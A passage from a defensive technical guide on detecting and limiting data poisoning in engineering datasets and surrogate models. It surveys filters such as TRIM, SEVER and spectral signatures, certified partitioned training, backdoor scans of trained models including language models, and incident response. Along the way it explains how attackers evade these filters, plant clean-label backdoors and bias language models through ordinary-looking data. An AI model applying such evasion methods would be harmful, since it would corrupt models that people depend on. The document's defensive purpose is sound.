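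Tests that take little computation can be run on every record to help choose which ones to recompute. The random sample from SPICE contained too few of the dataset's worst records to be representative, so Kuryla and colleagues also recomputed the configurations whose forces added up to a total far from zero. Some of those forces were wrong by tens of thousands of meV/Å, often in molecules containing bromine or iodine. The auditors of *ORCHID* likewise found that random samples missed rare errors with a common cause, such as percentages divided by 100 twice, while searches for specific kinds of mistake found them. Some records should still be chosen at random, because an attacker who knows the targeted tests can evade them.

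### Three different physical checks

A stored flow field can satisfy the laws of physics and still be the wrong answer. For a simple steady flow with velocity $u$, pressure $P$ (divided by density) and viscosity $\lambda$, one measure of how badly the field violates the momentum equation is

$$r(\lambda)=\lVert (u\cdot\nabla)u+\nabla P-\lambda\nabla^2u\rVert .$$

A *general equation check* tests whether $r$ is small for any plausible viscosity. It needs no rerun. The raw AirfRANS files store the separate terms of the equations, but an attacker could alter those too, so the auditor should derive them from the fields. The check catches crude edits but not the wrong-physics attack, in which the answer is a genuine solution for another viscosity.

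A *declared-parameter check* tests whether $r$ is small for the viscosity listed in the record. Liu and Liang expect this check to catch their attack if it is applied to each record. Rerunning the solver is more thorough, because a small $r$ doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. *PDE-OBS* (2026) makes this distinction about its own data, and the loosely stopped runs in the channel dataset illustrate it. Those runs satisfied the equations to within 0.1% for velocity and 1% for pressure by the solver's own measure, but the backflow was typically a third too short.

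An *input check* compares the stored input with the recipe that should have produced it. Saydam and Akgün regenerated the geometry files from the random seed and got identical files. AirfRANS file names contain the air speed, the angle and the numbers that define the airfoil, so an auditor can rebuild the shape from the name.

The table shows how different alterations fare. A "mark" here is a trigger that somebody has added to the stored input.

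| Altered record | General equation check | Rerun from the stored input with declared settings | Input check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crudely edited pressure field | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Marked input, answer for another viscosity | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Marked input, answer computed without the mark | Passes | Fails if the mark affects the flow enough | Fails |
| Marked input, answer computed with the mark | Passes | Passes | Fails |
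| Unusual but legitimate airfoil, honestly simulated | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Reruns cannot expose the clean-label records in the last two rows or the poisoned clips in the hotspot experiment. Checking the input helps only if the trigger is missing from the recipe. If the attacker chose the shape openly, as a dishonest designer would, the input will match the recipe.

A rerun on the same network can also reproduce a tampered solver's errors, as in the Fast16 case. The auditor should therefore install the solver from a trusted source on a machine outside the host's network and check a few records with a different program.

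### Measured data

The nearest equivalent to recomputing wind-tunnel results, material tests or factory defect counts is to measure again, preferably in another laboratory that doesn't know the original value. This is possible only if somebody has kept the specimens, so a company should store a random selection of them under the control of people who didn't make the measurements.

Two measurements $a$ and $b$ with standard uncertainties $s_a$ and $s_b$ are consistent, by a common rule, if

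$$|a-b|\le 2\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}.$$

For example, drag coefficients of 0.0102 ± 0.0001 and 0.0098 ± 0.0002 differ by 0.0004, just within the limit of 0.00045. But this 4% difference is enough to reverse the ranking of two similar airfoils. An attacker can therefore hide a larger bias in measured data than in the results of a steady simulation.

If the auditor can't repeat a measurement, they can compare the record with a second source. The *ORCHID* auditors checked every suspected error against the printed page from which the value came. This catches copying mistakes and later tampering, but not a false number in the original publication. To catch that, the auditor needs an independent measurement and should check that it isn't another copy of the published number.

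## Screening the data with statistics

Recomputing every record often takes too much computation, and is sometimes impossible. A statistical filter compares each record with the others and removes those that don't fit. It needs no solver, so a company can run it on a whole archive. Filters are good at finding typing errors and clumsy attacks, but they do much worse against an attacker who has prepared for them. In some experiments, the model was less accurate with the filter than without it.

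### TRIM keeps the records that fit best

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, proposed a filter called TRIM for linear regression, which fits a straight line (or its equivalent for many inputs) to numerical answers. The user has to say how many of the $N$ records are false. If that number is $p$, TRIM works like this:

1. Pick $N-p$ records at random and fit a line to them.
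2. Measure the gap between the stored and the predicted answer for all $N$ records.
3. Keep the $N-p$ records with the smallest gaps and fit a new line to those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops changing.

The six airfoils from the earlier toy example show how this works. Someone has lowered the drag values of the 14% and 16% airfoils, so $p=2$. Drag is in units of 0.0001. The first random group is the 10%, 12%, 16% and 18% airfoils.

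| Thickness | Stored drag | First line predicts | Gap | Second line predicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 | 80.7 | 0.7 | 80 | 0 |
| 10% | 84 | 83.3 | 0.7 | 84 | 0 |
| 12% | 88 | 85.9 | 2.1 | 88 | 0 |
| 14% (false) | 78 | 88.5 | 10.5 | 92 | 14 |
| 16% (false) | 82 | 91.1 | 9.1 | 96 | 14 |
| 18% | 100 | 93.7 | 6.3 | 100 | 0 |

The two false records have the largest gaps in the first round, even though one of them was used to fit the line. TRIM drops both, and the second line passes exactly through the other four records.

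TRIM can reach the wrong answer if it starts from a different group. If it starts from the 8%, 10%, 12% and 14% airfoils, it ends up keeping both false records and discarding the genuine ones for 12% and 18%. The final line is almost flat, so thick airfoils seem to have no more drag than thin ones. Of the 15 possible starting groups, seven lead to the right line, seven lead to a wrong one, and one produces a tie. The remedy is to start from many random groups and keep the result with the smallest remaining error.

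Jagielski and colleagues prove a guarantee for the best possible choice of records. If there is one false record for every ten clean ones, the model's mean squared error on at least 90% of the clean records is at most 11% above the training loss of a model trained without the false ones. The guarantee doesn't cover wrong answers like the one above, or the remaining 10% of clean records, which might be all the thick airfoils. In tests on health, loan and house-price data, TRIM's errors were within 1% of those of the clean models.

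### SEVER and spectral methods

A false record can pull the model so far towards itself that its gap becomes small. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, therefore look at how each record pulls. They first train the model on everything. For each record $i$ they then compute the gradient $g_i$, a list of numbers that shows how the record's error would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. The gradients of clean records should point in many directions, while false records that work together pull in the same one. SEVER finds the direction $v$ along which the gradients vary most and gives each record the score

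$$\tau_i = \bigl((g_i - \bar g)\cdot v\bigr)^2,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient. It removes the records with the highest scores, retrains the model and repeats the process. The repetition matters, because some false records score zero until others are gone.

To decide how many records to remove with SEVER, the user needs a rough estimate of the fraction that are poisoned. The method also assumes that the gradients of the clean records don't vary too much in any one direction. On a drug-design dataset with 10% false records added, SEVER reached a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for simpler filters and 1.23 for a model trained without the false records. Most of the simpler filters did worse than removing nothing because they removed mainly good records, which left the false ones with more influence.

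Spectral methods apply the same calculation to a neural network's internal features, the numbers that a late layer computes for each input. For each label, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, find the direction in which the features of the training records vary most and remove the records furthest out along it. They then retrain the network from scratch. A network that has learned a backdoor should represent the trigger strongly, because the trigger predicts the label well. In their tests, adding 250 poisoned pictures to a class of 5,000 was enough for an attack success rate of about 90%. After filtering and retraining, the rate fell to within one percentage point of a clean network's. The same calculation on the raw pixels did not work.

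The method needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned records, and it is less reliable when there are few of them. Tran and colleagues prove that it separates poisoned from clean records if the distance between the two groups' average features is at least $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned fraction within the class and $\sigma$ limits the spread of each group. The required distance is about $11\sigma$ when 5% of the class is poisoned, $24\sigma$ at 1% and $77\sigma$ at 0.1%. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, and the method may work with less separation. But backdoors can also work at low fractions, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), where attacks on models of program code succeeded every time with 1% of the examples poisoned.

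Clean-label attacks are even harder to detect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried the spectral method on 800 correctly labelled pictures, 100 of which were poisoned with a trigger that was not visible. The method flagged 135 pictures, but in most of the tests none of them were poisoned. The method is also difficult to apply to surrogate models, because their records have no labels to group by. An engineer could group airfoils by thickness or air speed instead, but these experiments don't show whether that would work.

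### Leaving out one source at a time

If the archive names an author for every record, the company can test each contributor's records as a group. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes one method. The defender trains one model on all the data and another without the records from one source, then compares their accuracy on a trusted test set. If the second model is more accurate, the defender permanently removes that source's records before testing the next source. An archive with 50 contributors needs roughly 50 extra training runs, far fewer than testing every record separately would require.

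If there is no trusted test set, the defender can split each source's records between a training set and an evaluation set. When testing a source, the defender must leave its records out of both sets, because false records in the evaluation set would make the source look more reliable. In a small simulated example by Baracaldo and colleagues, removing the false records from only the training set lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%. Removing them from the evaluation set as well raised it to 93%.

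In the main experiment, 200 of the 1,000 training points were false. The method needed about 120 trusted points before it helped, and about 280 to perform nearly as well as a model trained on clean data. That is a lot for a project with only about 100 simulations. The method also stopped helping once half the sources were dishonest. In another setting, with a tenth of the sources dishonest, the filtered model was slightly less accurate than the unfiltered one (83.4% against 85.8%).

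For design archives, the method's main weakness is that it catches only sources that lower accuracy on the trusted test set, and a backdoor normally doesn't lower it. Baracaldo and colleagues also treat the sources as independent, so two colluding designers might help each other avoid detection.

### False records that look normal

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) gave the classic demonstration of how to get past statistical filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They added about 124 false e-mails to the 4,137 used to train a spam filter, an increase of 3%. The defender removed the most unusual 5% of each class before training, but the spam filter's error still rose from 3% to 24%. On a set of film reviews, the same approach raised the error from 12% to 29%.

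The attack had to get past five ways of measuring "unusual". Two used the distance from the average of the class, and one the distance to the nearest neighbours. Another, similar to TRIM, used the model's error on the record. The last measured how much of the record the main patterns in the data failed to explain. Koh and colleagues used two ideas to evade them:

- They placed the false records close together, so that each had near neighbours and the model had more to gain from fitting them.
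- They chose a bad model in advance and looked for records that this model would fit well. Training on those records pushed the real model towards the bad one, and the errors on the false records stayed small.

The filters had stopped all earlier attacks, but those attacks were not designed to evade them. This is a good reason to distrust a filter that its inventors tested only on old attacks.

The attacker in this study had great advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. The attacks were also less effective on two image datasets. SEVER, which was not among the five filters, worked better. With 1% false e-mails made by the same method, it kept the error below 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other filters. At 3%, six of the 48 attacks got past two rounds of SEVER, but a third round brought the error back to 7.4% or less. However,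 the attacks were not designed to evade SEVER.

### Stealthy attacks on regression

Surrogate models predict numbers, so regression is the case that matters most to engineers. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues study an attacker who wants to do damage and also avoid detection. The attacker chooses the false records $D_p$ to maximise

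$$\alpha\, L_{\text{val}} - (1-\alpha)\, R.$$

$L_{\text{val}}$ is the error that a model trained on the poisoned set makes on clean validation data. $R$ is the risk of detection. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the attacker values damage over stealth, from 0 (only stealth matters) to 1 (only damage matters). The researchers rescale both terms so that neither dominates.

The risk is defined as

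$$R = L(D_p, f+\sigma)\; L(D_p, f-\sigma),$$

where $f$ is the clean model's prediction, $\sigma$ its typical error, and $L$ the error of the false records measured against a shifted prediction. $R$ is zero if all the false records lie one typical error above the clean model's predictions, or all of them one below. A cautious attacker therefore makes each false record about as wrong as an ordinary record, and makes up for the weaker effect by adding more of them.

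The researchers tried the attack on four datasets:

| What the model predicts | Training records | Inputs per record | Models attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates on loans | 3,361 | 88 | Linear regression, neural network |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | Linear regression, neural network |
| House prices in Boston | 253 | 13 | Linear regression |
| Energy use of appliances | 9,868 | 16 | Linear regression |

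The neural network was small, with two hidden layers of 32 and 8 units. The poisoned fraction ranged from 0 to 45%, and each result is an average over ten random splits of the data. The defences were TRIM, SEVER and Huber regression, an older method that gives less weight to records with large errors.

Without a defence, the stealthy attacks did less damage than the bold ones, but they got past the defences much more easily. At $\alpha = 0.1$, most of the defended models had a larger error than a model with no defence. Even against the boldest attack, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was false, and did harm above that. The attack did more damage to the neural networks than to linear regression, and the defences generally helped the networks less.

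A likely reason is that many false records can move the model so far that the clean records have the larger errors, so the filter removes the clean ones. In a simple synthetic example, TRIM began to fail when about 24% of the records were false, even though it was given their exact number.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older filters. The researchers set TRIM and SEVER to discard 40% of the records, regardless of how many were poisoned. If only 5% are poisoned, this setting removes at least 37% of the good records, which may account for part of the harm. Jagielski and colleagues got much better results for TRIM, but they assumed the defender knew what fraction of the records was poisoned.

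The study also assumes a very well-informed attacker, who knows the training data, the inputs, the type of model and how the company trains it, but not which defence it uses. An engineer who works on the model could know all this, but a contest participant could hardly know it about a company's model. The attack raises the model's error in general, so the results don't show how well filters would catch a 3% bias on one kind of airfoil. Poisoned data are probably easier to detect among simulation results than among house prices, since a steady solver produces almost no random noise.

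### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a new defence, BayesClean, which needs neither a trusted dataset nor the number of false records. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each record a predicted value $\mu$ and a variance that shows how uncertain the prediction is:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{\beta} + x^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\, x.$$

The first term is the noise in the data, which the method estimates from the records. The second is the uncertainty about the model's weights, which is larger for unusual inputs $x$. False records that conflict with the clean ones raise the noise estimate, which widens the band of acceptable values around $\mu$. BayesClean is then less likely to throw out clean records once the false ones have shifted the model.

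BayesClean accepts records within $0.5\sigma_*$ of the prediction, flags those between $0.5\sigma_*$ and $1.5\sigma_*$ for inspection, and rejects the rest. In the experiments, the researchers rejected the flagged records too.

When few records were false and the attack was bold, BayesClean did about as well as the other defences. It did better than most once more than 20% to 30% of records were false, including against stealthy attacks. DUTI, another defence, which needs a small trusted dataset, also did well except on house prices. With neural networks the benefit was less reliable, and some defended models were again worse than undefended ones.

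BayesClean helps mainly when more than 20% of records are false, which limits its use for an engineering archive. In an archive of 1,000 airfoils, that means at least 200 false records, more than any one contributor should be able to add. BayesClean offers less protection against an insider who alters five records.

The acceptance band is also very narrow. If the errors follow a bell curve and the band is the same width on both sides, only 38% of good records lie within it, so a set of 103 simulations would shrink to about 39. The band also comes from a linear model, so correct records could fall outside it wherever the true relationship curves sharply. With simulated data, recomputing the flagged records would make more sense than rejecting them.

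### Filters for language-model data

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained language models on short, ordinary-looking answers from another model that had been instructed to favour a target such as the United Kingdom. The trained models picked up the preference. None of 11 defences on the data reliably prevented this, including spectral signatures and a language model given an exact description of the attack. In a follow-up, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the researchers say they don't know what in the data carries the preference. However, most of the tests used only poisoned examples, and the effect depended on the poisoned fraction, so the result is weaker evidence about a few bad records in a large archive.

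*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on a dataset with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. Most of the filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best found fewer than half.

The quality filters that prepare web text for training are no better at separating poisoned text from clean text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that they kept poisoned and clean versions of the same material at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other. One filter passed 43% of the text from the Poison Fountain campaign but only 11% of ordinary English web pages.

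*TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for captioned pictures, found at least 90% of the poisoned examples in each of 19 datasets. Three older filters averaged between 7% and 47% on the same datasets.

### Good records that look bad

Unusual records are often the most important ones to keep. When a wing tilts too steeply, the air separates from its upper surface and lift drops suddenly, which is called stall. A dataset may contain only a few such cases, and their lift and drag don't fit the pattern of the rest. A filter would probably also flag rare layouts, such as the 164 unfamiliar hotspots that two published detectors failed on, even though a detector needs to learn from clips like these.

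Outliers can also be bad records. On the drug-design data, when few false records were present, every filter gave a lower error than training on the original data, apparently because the original already contained some bad records. A filter cannot distinguish bad records from valuable rare cases because it measures only how unusual a record is.

Suppose an archive has 1,000 airfoils, of which ten are false and 30 show stall. The table shows how many good records the filter would remove at four settings from the experiments above, even if it ranked all ten false records as the most suspicious.

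| Setting | Records removed | Good records among them | Share of good records lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the number of false records (spectral method) | 15 | 5 | 0.5% |
| About twice the number of false records (SEVER, drug data) | 20 | 10 | 1% |
| 5% of the data (Koh and colleagues) | 50 | 40 | 4% |
| 40% of the data (stealthy regression study) | 400 | 390 | 39% |

A company can use the first two settings only if it knows roughly how many records are false, which it normally doesn't. In the third row, the 4% loss is 40 good records, which could include all 30 stall cases, since these are the most unusual records after the false ones. The surrogate model would then have learned nothing about stall, but its average error might hardly change, especially if the company had filtered the test set in the same way.

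A real filter would also miss some of the false records. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, it flags about 59 records, of which 15% are false. Deleting all 59 would discard about 50 good records, but rerunning them would take about a day at 25 minutes each. It is therefore best to use a filter to choose records for the recomputation audit, and to delete only those that fail it.

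Clean-label records will pass the rerun, so the company should also check whether most of the flagged records come from one contributor. For chip layouts, adding counterexamples, as in *Bias Busters*, is better than deleting the flagged records.

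## Limiting damage in training, design approval and recovery

Some false records may get past every check described so far. A careful attacker can keep a bias small enough to fall within a rerun's tolerance, and clean-label records pass a rerun. A team can still limit the damage by changing how it trains the model and what it requires before anyone relies on a prediction.

### Splitting the training data

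If one model learns from the whole dataset, a single false record can influence every prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, avoid this by training many models on separate parts of the data:

1. A fixed rule assigns each record to one of $k$ groups. The rule depends only on the record's own contents, so adding a record never moves the others.
2. The team trains one model on each group.
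3. Every model votes on a new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing one record changes one group, and therefore at most one vote. If the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, each changed vote narrows the gap by at most two. The result stays the same as long as the attacker adds or removes no more than

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

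records (the rule for breaking ties can lower this by one). For example, if 41 of 51 hotspot detectors call a clip a hotspot and ten don't, the attacker needs at least 16 records to reverse the decision. This is true whatever the records contain and even if the attacker knows the method, which no statistical filter can promise. It covers backdoors too, with a condition that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) spells out: the trigger must not fool models that never saw a poisoned record.

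The drawback is that each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The last column of the table shows how many records can be added or removed with half of the test images still provably classified correctly.

| Images | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
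| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

Digits are so easy to classify that 50 examples are enough to train a fairly good model. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, going from 50 to 250 models made both the accuracy and the guarantee worse, because weak models disagree and the voting margins shrink. Results were much better when Levine and Feizi assumed that the attacker could falsify only labels. Each model could then learn general features from all the images and take only the labels from its own group. With 50 models, the vote was 91% accurate on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 25 false labels. An airfoil archive might fit that assumption if the team can rebuild every shape from its recipe, but nobody seems to have tried this method on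 surrogate models.

A guarantee against nine or 20 records does not protect against a designer who adds thousands of clips, since these would end up in every group. Grouping the records by contributor makes more sense in that case, as in the three-team vote described earlier. The vote margin then determines how many dishonest contributors the vote can tolerate, instead of how many false records.

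Refinements probably can't remove the basic trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each record in several models and gets somewhat stronger guarantees. But according to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if a model needs about $n$ clean records to get a prediction right, no defence can withstand many more than $N/n$ poisoned records in a dataset of $N$. If so, partitioned training is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible. If a surrogate needs 50 simulations to be useful, a dataset of 103 could withstand perhaps two false ones.

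### The median of 11 surrogate models

Surrogate models predict numbers, so their predictions can't be combined by majority vote in the same way. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses the median instead. Suppose a team divides the 103 training simulations of ML4CFD into 11 groups and trains one model on each. Five poisoned records can corrupt at most five models, which leaves at least six clean ones. The median is the sixth of the 11 predictions in order of size, so it stays within the range of the clean predictions. For example, if five corrupted models all predict absurdly low drag, the median is the lowest clean prediction.

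The team can also ask how many corrupted models it would take to push the median above a chosen limit. If $a$ of the $T$ models predict a value at or below the limit, and $T$ is odd, the answer is more than

$$R = a-\frac{T+1}{2}.$$

If all 11 models predict a drag coefficient of at most 0.0110, then $R$ is 5. If only eight do, it is 2.

This works for altered records only if they stay in their original groups. Under Levine and Feizi's rule, an altered record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because its new contents may move it to another group. Five altered simulations could then affect ten of the 11 models. The team can prevent this by using the record numbers in the signed manifest to assign groups.

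Each model would have only nine or ten simulations to learn from, which is very few for a problem with varying shapes, speeds and angles. The guarantee depends on how closely the clean models agree. Suppose the six clean models predict 98, 99, 100, 101, 103 and 105 (in units of 0.0001) and the five corrupted ones all predict 60. The average would be about 82, while the median would be 98. The median is much closer to the clean predictions, but it is still 2.5% below their middle, and an error of that size can reverse the ranking of two similar airfoils. Real models trained on nine simulations would probably disagree much more than these.

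Such guarantees can be loose. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests on about 2,600 house sales in Ames, Iowa, their best method guaranteed that half of the predictions would stay within 15% of the true price if an attacker changed up to 1% of the records. That margin is too wide for an engineer comparing airfoils whose drag differs by 2%. Splitting the data also reduced the share of accurate predictions by up to 28%, depending on the dataset and the number of groups.

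With such small groups, the team can strengthen the guarantee by training each model once on its whole group and once with each record left out. This takes 114 short training runs for the 103 simulations. If every version still predicts a drag below the limit, no single deletion can push any of the models over it, and the ensemble can lose any 11 records, instead of five, without its result crossing the limit. This helps against an attacker who has only added records, because deleting them would restore the clean dataset, but it doesn't cover altered records.

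The guarantee fails if the groups share anything an attacker can influence. Levine and Feizi found that an earlier training program had computed its scaling constants from the whole dataset, and they changed it to compute them separately for each group. Engineers routinely rescale pressures and velocities, so they could easily make the same mistake. A malicious conversion script would also corrupt all 11 groups.

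For 103 simulations, it still seems better to rerun all of them and train one model on the verified data. Partitioned training is more attractive for measurements that nobody can repeat and for large layout archives with many contributors. Even there, small classes can be a problem. The fourth part of the ICCAD 2012 set has 95 training hotspots, so each of 11 detectors would be trained on only eight or nine.

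### A good test score and a fragile model

The team's next chance to catch poisoning is when it tests the trained model. A good score on ordinary test records doesn't rule out a backdoor and can also hide a more general weakness.

He, Tian and colleagues, in *Deferred Poisoning*, add faint noise to the training images and leave the labels correct. They choose the noise so that the trained network fits each image well, but its error rises steeply as soon as the image changes slightly. Near a point where the error $L$ is level, a small disturbance $h$ changes it by about

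$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,h^{\mathsf T}Hh,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the error with respect to the input. The attack makes the entries of $H$ large. There is no trigger, and the attacker doesn't need to know which network the victim will train, but the researchers assume access to the entire training set.

On a set of small photographs called TinyImageNet, one network was 72% accurate on clean test images whether or not its training data had been poisoned with noise. But poisoning reduced the smallest disturbance that could fool it, measured by one standard method, from 0.28% to 0.09% of the image's overall size. On CIFAR-10, poisoning also made another network more sensitive to random noise in the test images, which lowered its accuracy from 89% to 80% after training on clean data and from 75% to 45% after training on poisoned data.

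The 75% result shows that the attack is not always as stealthy as He and colleagues suggest, because a drop of 14 percentage points on clean images would worry most teams if they knew what score to expect. The attack has also been tested only on image classifiers, but engineering models routinely face small disturbances, for instance when someone exports a shape from a different drawing program. A team can test a model's sensitivity to them by moving the points on an airfoil's surface by less than the solver's numerical error and checking that the predicted drag hardly changes. If the archive keeps the recipe for each shape, rebuilding the shapes would reveal any added noise before training.

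### Searching for a trigger

A more ambitious test is to search the finished model for a backdoor. The largest programme of this kind was TrojAI, which the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, started in 2020. In each round, NIST trained clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors that had to tell them apart without seeing the training data. According to NIST's *Spotlight* (2023), more than 14,000 of the models are public, so a company can test a detector on them before relying on it.

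*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for unusual statistics in the model's internal numbers. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the tester has similar models to compare with. *Trigger inversion* searches for a small change to the input that would push the model towards a particular answer. It takes much more computation but was arguably more successful.

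The scores below are for trigger inversion and come from the best listed team in each round. A score of 1 means the detector ranked every backdoored model above every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Models searched | Best score in each round |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers and object detectors | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Older language models, for tasks such as answering questions | 0.92 to 0.95 |
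| Detector of malicious phone apps | 0.99 |
| Detector of malicious network traffic | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1.00 |

The perfect score for large language models seems to conflict with the report's executive summary, which calls these models an unsolved security crisis. The test models had strong backdoors, with attack success rates above 95%. When the testers ran the four best detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied greatly, and the worst was about as good as guessing. A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can submit the same flawed layout several times.

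One of the winning methods, BAIT, searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, giving it the first token (a word or part of a word) tends to bring out the rest, so BAIT tries every possible first token. This suits a backdoor that always produces the same message, but it might miss one that hides a small flaw in Verilog code, because the code is different every time.

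Even a good detector can give mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, only about 8% of the flagged models do. Some of the wrongly flagged models will have what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are shortcuts learned from untampered data, such as relying on grass to identify cows. These shortcuts are worth fixing, but they are not evidence of an attack.

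None of the rounds involved hotspot detectors or surrogate models, and methods that worked on one kind of model often needed much extra work for another. Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion method, had already failed on hotspot detectors. For a surrogate model, a scan would look for small changes that sharply lower the predicted drag, but clean surrogates have such errors too. Scanning is therefore most worthwhile for a language model from an outside supplier. For hotspot detectors and surrogate models, the time is probably better spent checking the designs.

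### Approving a design

Reese and colleagues conclude that organisations should combine several safeguards because no single one is enough. In engineering, the most valuable safeguard doesn't depend on the trained model. The design team reruns the chosen design in the reference solver, on a trusted installation, and bases its approval on that result.

The team should record the gap between the predicted and recomputed values for every winning design. Optimisers tend to select designs that the surrogate overrates, so winners normally do worse than predicted, and the team should compare each gap with those of earlier winners rather than with the average test error. If winners usually fall 2% short of their predictions, the team has good reason to investigate one that falls 6% short, or a series of shortfalls that all involve thick airfoils.

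A physical test can then reveal mistakes that the solver and the surrogate share. If the solver's turbulence model is unsuitable, or someone has tampered with the solver, the rerun may match a false prediction. A wind tunnel test does not depend on either program. It is less precise than a repeated simulation, so it will catch a wing that stalls too early but may miss a 2% bias in drag.

Companies should also keep their rule-based checks when they introduce a model. Minimum wire spacing, a limit on wing thickness and a formal comparison of two circuits don't depend on training data, so poisoning can't change them. However, these checks catch different errors than the model does. In the hotspot attack, the flawed layouts obeyed every design rule.

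These checks catch bad designs that the model overrated but, as the earlier airfoil example showed, miss good designs that it wrongly rejected. Rerunning some rejected designs at random is a weak remedy. If a poisoned model has wrongly rejected ten of 200 candidates, rerunning ten at random has only a 41% chance of including one of them. It is more efficient to rate the candidates with a second method, such as an older formula or a fast conventional program, and rerun those that score well but were rejected by the model.

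Chip layouts have a similar gap if the company fully simulates only the areas that the detector flags, as in Samsung's test. The company can also simulate a random sample of the unflagged area, but how well this works depends on how common the flaw is. With a 1% sample, the chance of finding at least one hidden hotspot is about 18% if there are 20 and 95% if there are 300. A single hotspot in an important block would almost certainly be missed. It is safer to simulate the most important blocks in full. For the rest, the company can also check for matches in a library of known bad patterns that doesn't come from the detector's training data.

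### After a discovery

Suppose the invented chip company finds that one designer has added 3,000 harmless clips, all with the same small metal shape in the same position. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a standard component the designer often uses. The company should investigate, but it needs to limit the possible damage first.

The affected organization should immediately stop using the detector to decide which areas to skip, and either simulate everything or go back to a detector from before the clips arrived. It should also block changes to the archive but keep the clips, because deleting them early would destroy evidence and make it harder to reproduce what the detector learned.

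Next, someone outside the archive team copies the archive, the access logs, the scripts, the list of training records and the detector, and stores the copies with their fingerprints. That person should copy the logs first because many systems overwrite them after a few weeks. All of this should happen before anyone questions the designer, who may still have access to some of the files.

The company then uses its register to find every model trained on the clips and every layout those models helped approve. Designs that have not yet gone to the factory are the most urgent because they are still cheap to correct. In this case the company happens to know the suspected trigger, so it can search all its layouts for that shape and simulate each place where it occurs, which is much quicker than simulating every chip again.

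The company should warn other users even if the investigation is unfinished. If the clips came from a public dataset, it should contact the host privately. If it passed the data or the detector to a partner, it should tell the partner directly. A useful warning gives the fingerprints of the suspect records, the dates, the observed effect and what is still uncertain, but need not name a suspect.

An investigator often starts from a strange prediction without knowing which records caused it. Influence functions estimate how much each training record contributed to a prediction, but Li, Li and colleagues, in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, found that even advanced versions did not reliably identify the poisoned ones. Their own method needs only one example of the bad behaviour. The full paper, *Delta-Influence* (2024), tests it on three attacks, one of them clean-label. Both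 papers cover only image classifiers, so investigators could use the method to choose which records in an engineering archive to inspect, but shouldn't delete records based on its results alone.

### Retraining from a trusted version

Removing only the records proved to be false is risky. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes a case in which an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining from scratch without 80% of the manipulated records didn't get rid of the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the new model learns the same behaviour from the poisoned records nobody has found. The hotspot experiments suggest the same. If an attacker added 5,300 clips and the company found 80% of them, 1,060 would remain, and the detector in those experiments began to fail at between 180 and 530.

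Removing only some of the poisoned records can trigger an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, the attacker plants two sets of records whose effects cancel out, so the model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the owner to remove one set, and the other takes effect when the owner retrains the model. An insider could do something similar by reporting a few records in the archive as mistakes.

The company should therefore go back to a signed version from before the suspect had access, recheck later additions before restoring them, and leave out everything from the suspect account until someone has cleared it. It will lose some good records. With partitioned training, the team has to retrain only the models whose groups contained suspect records.

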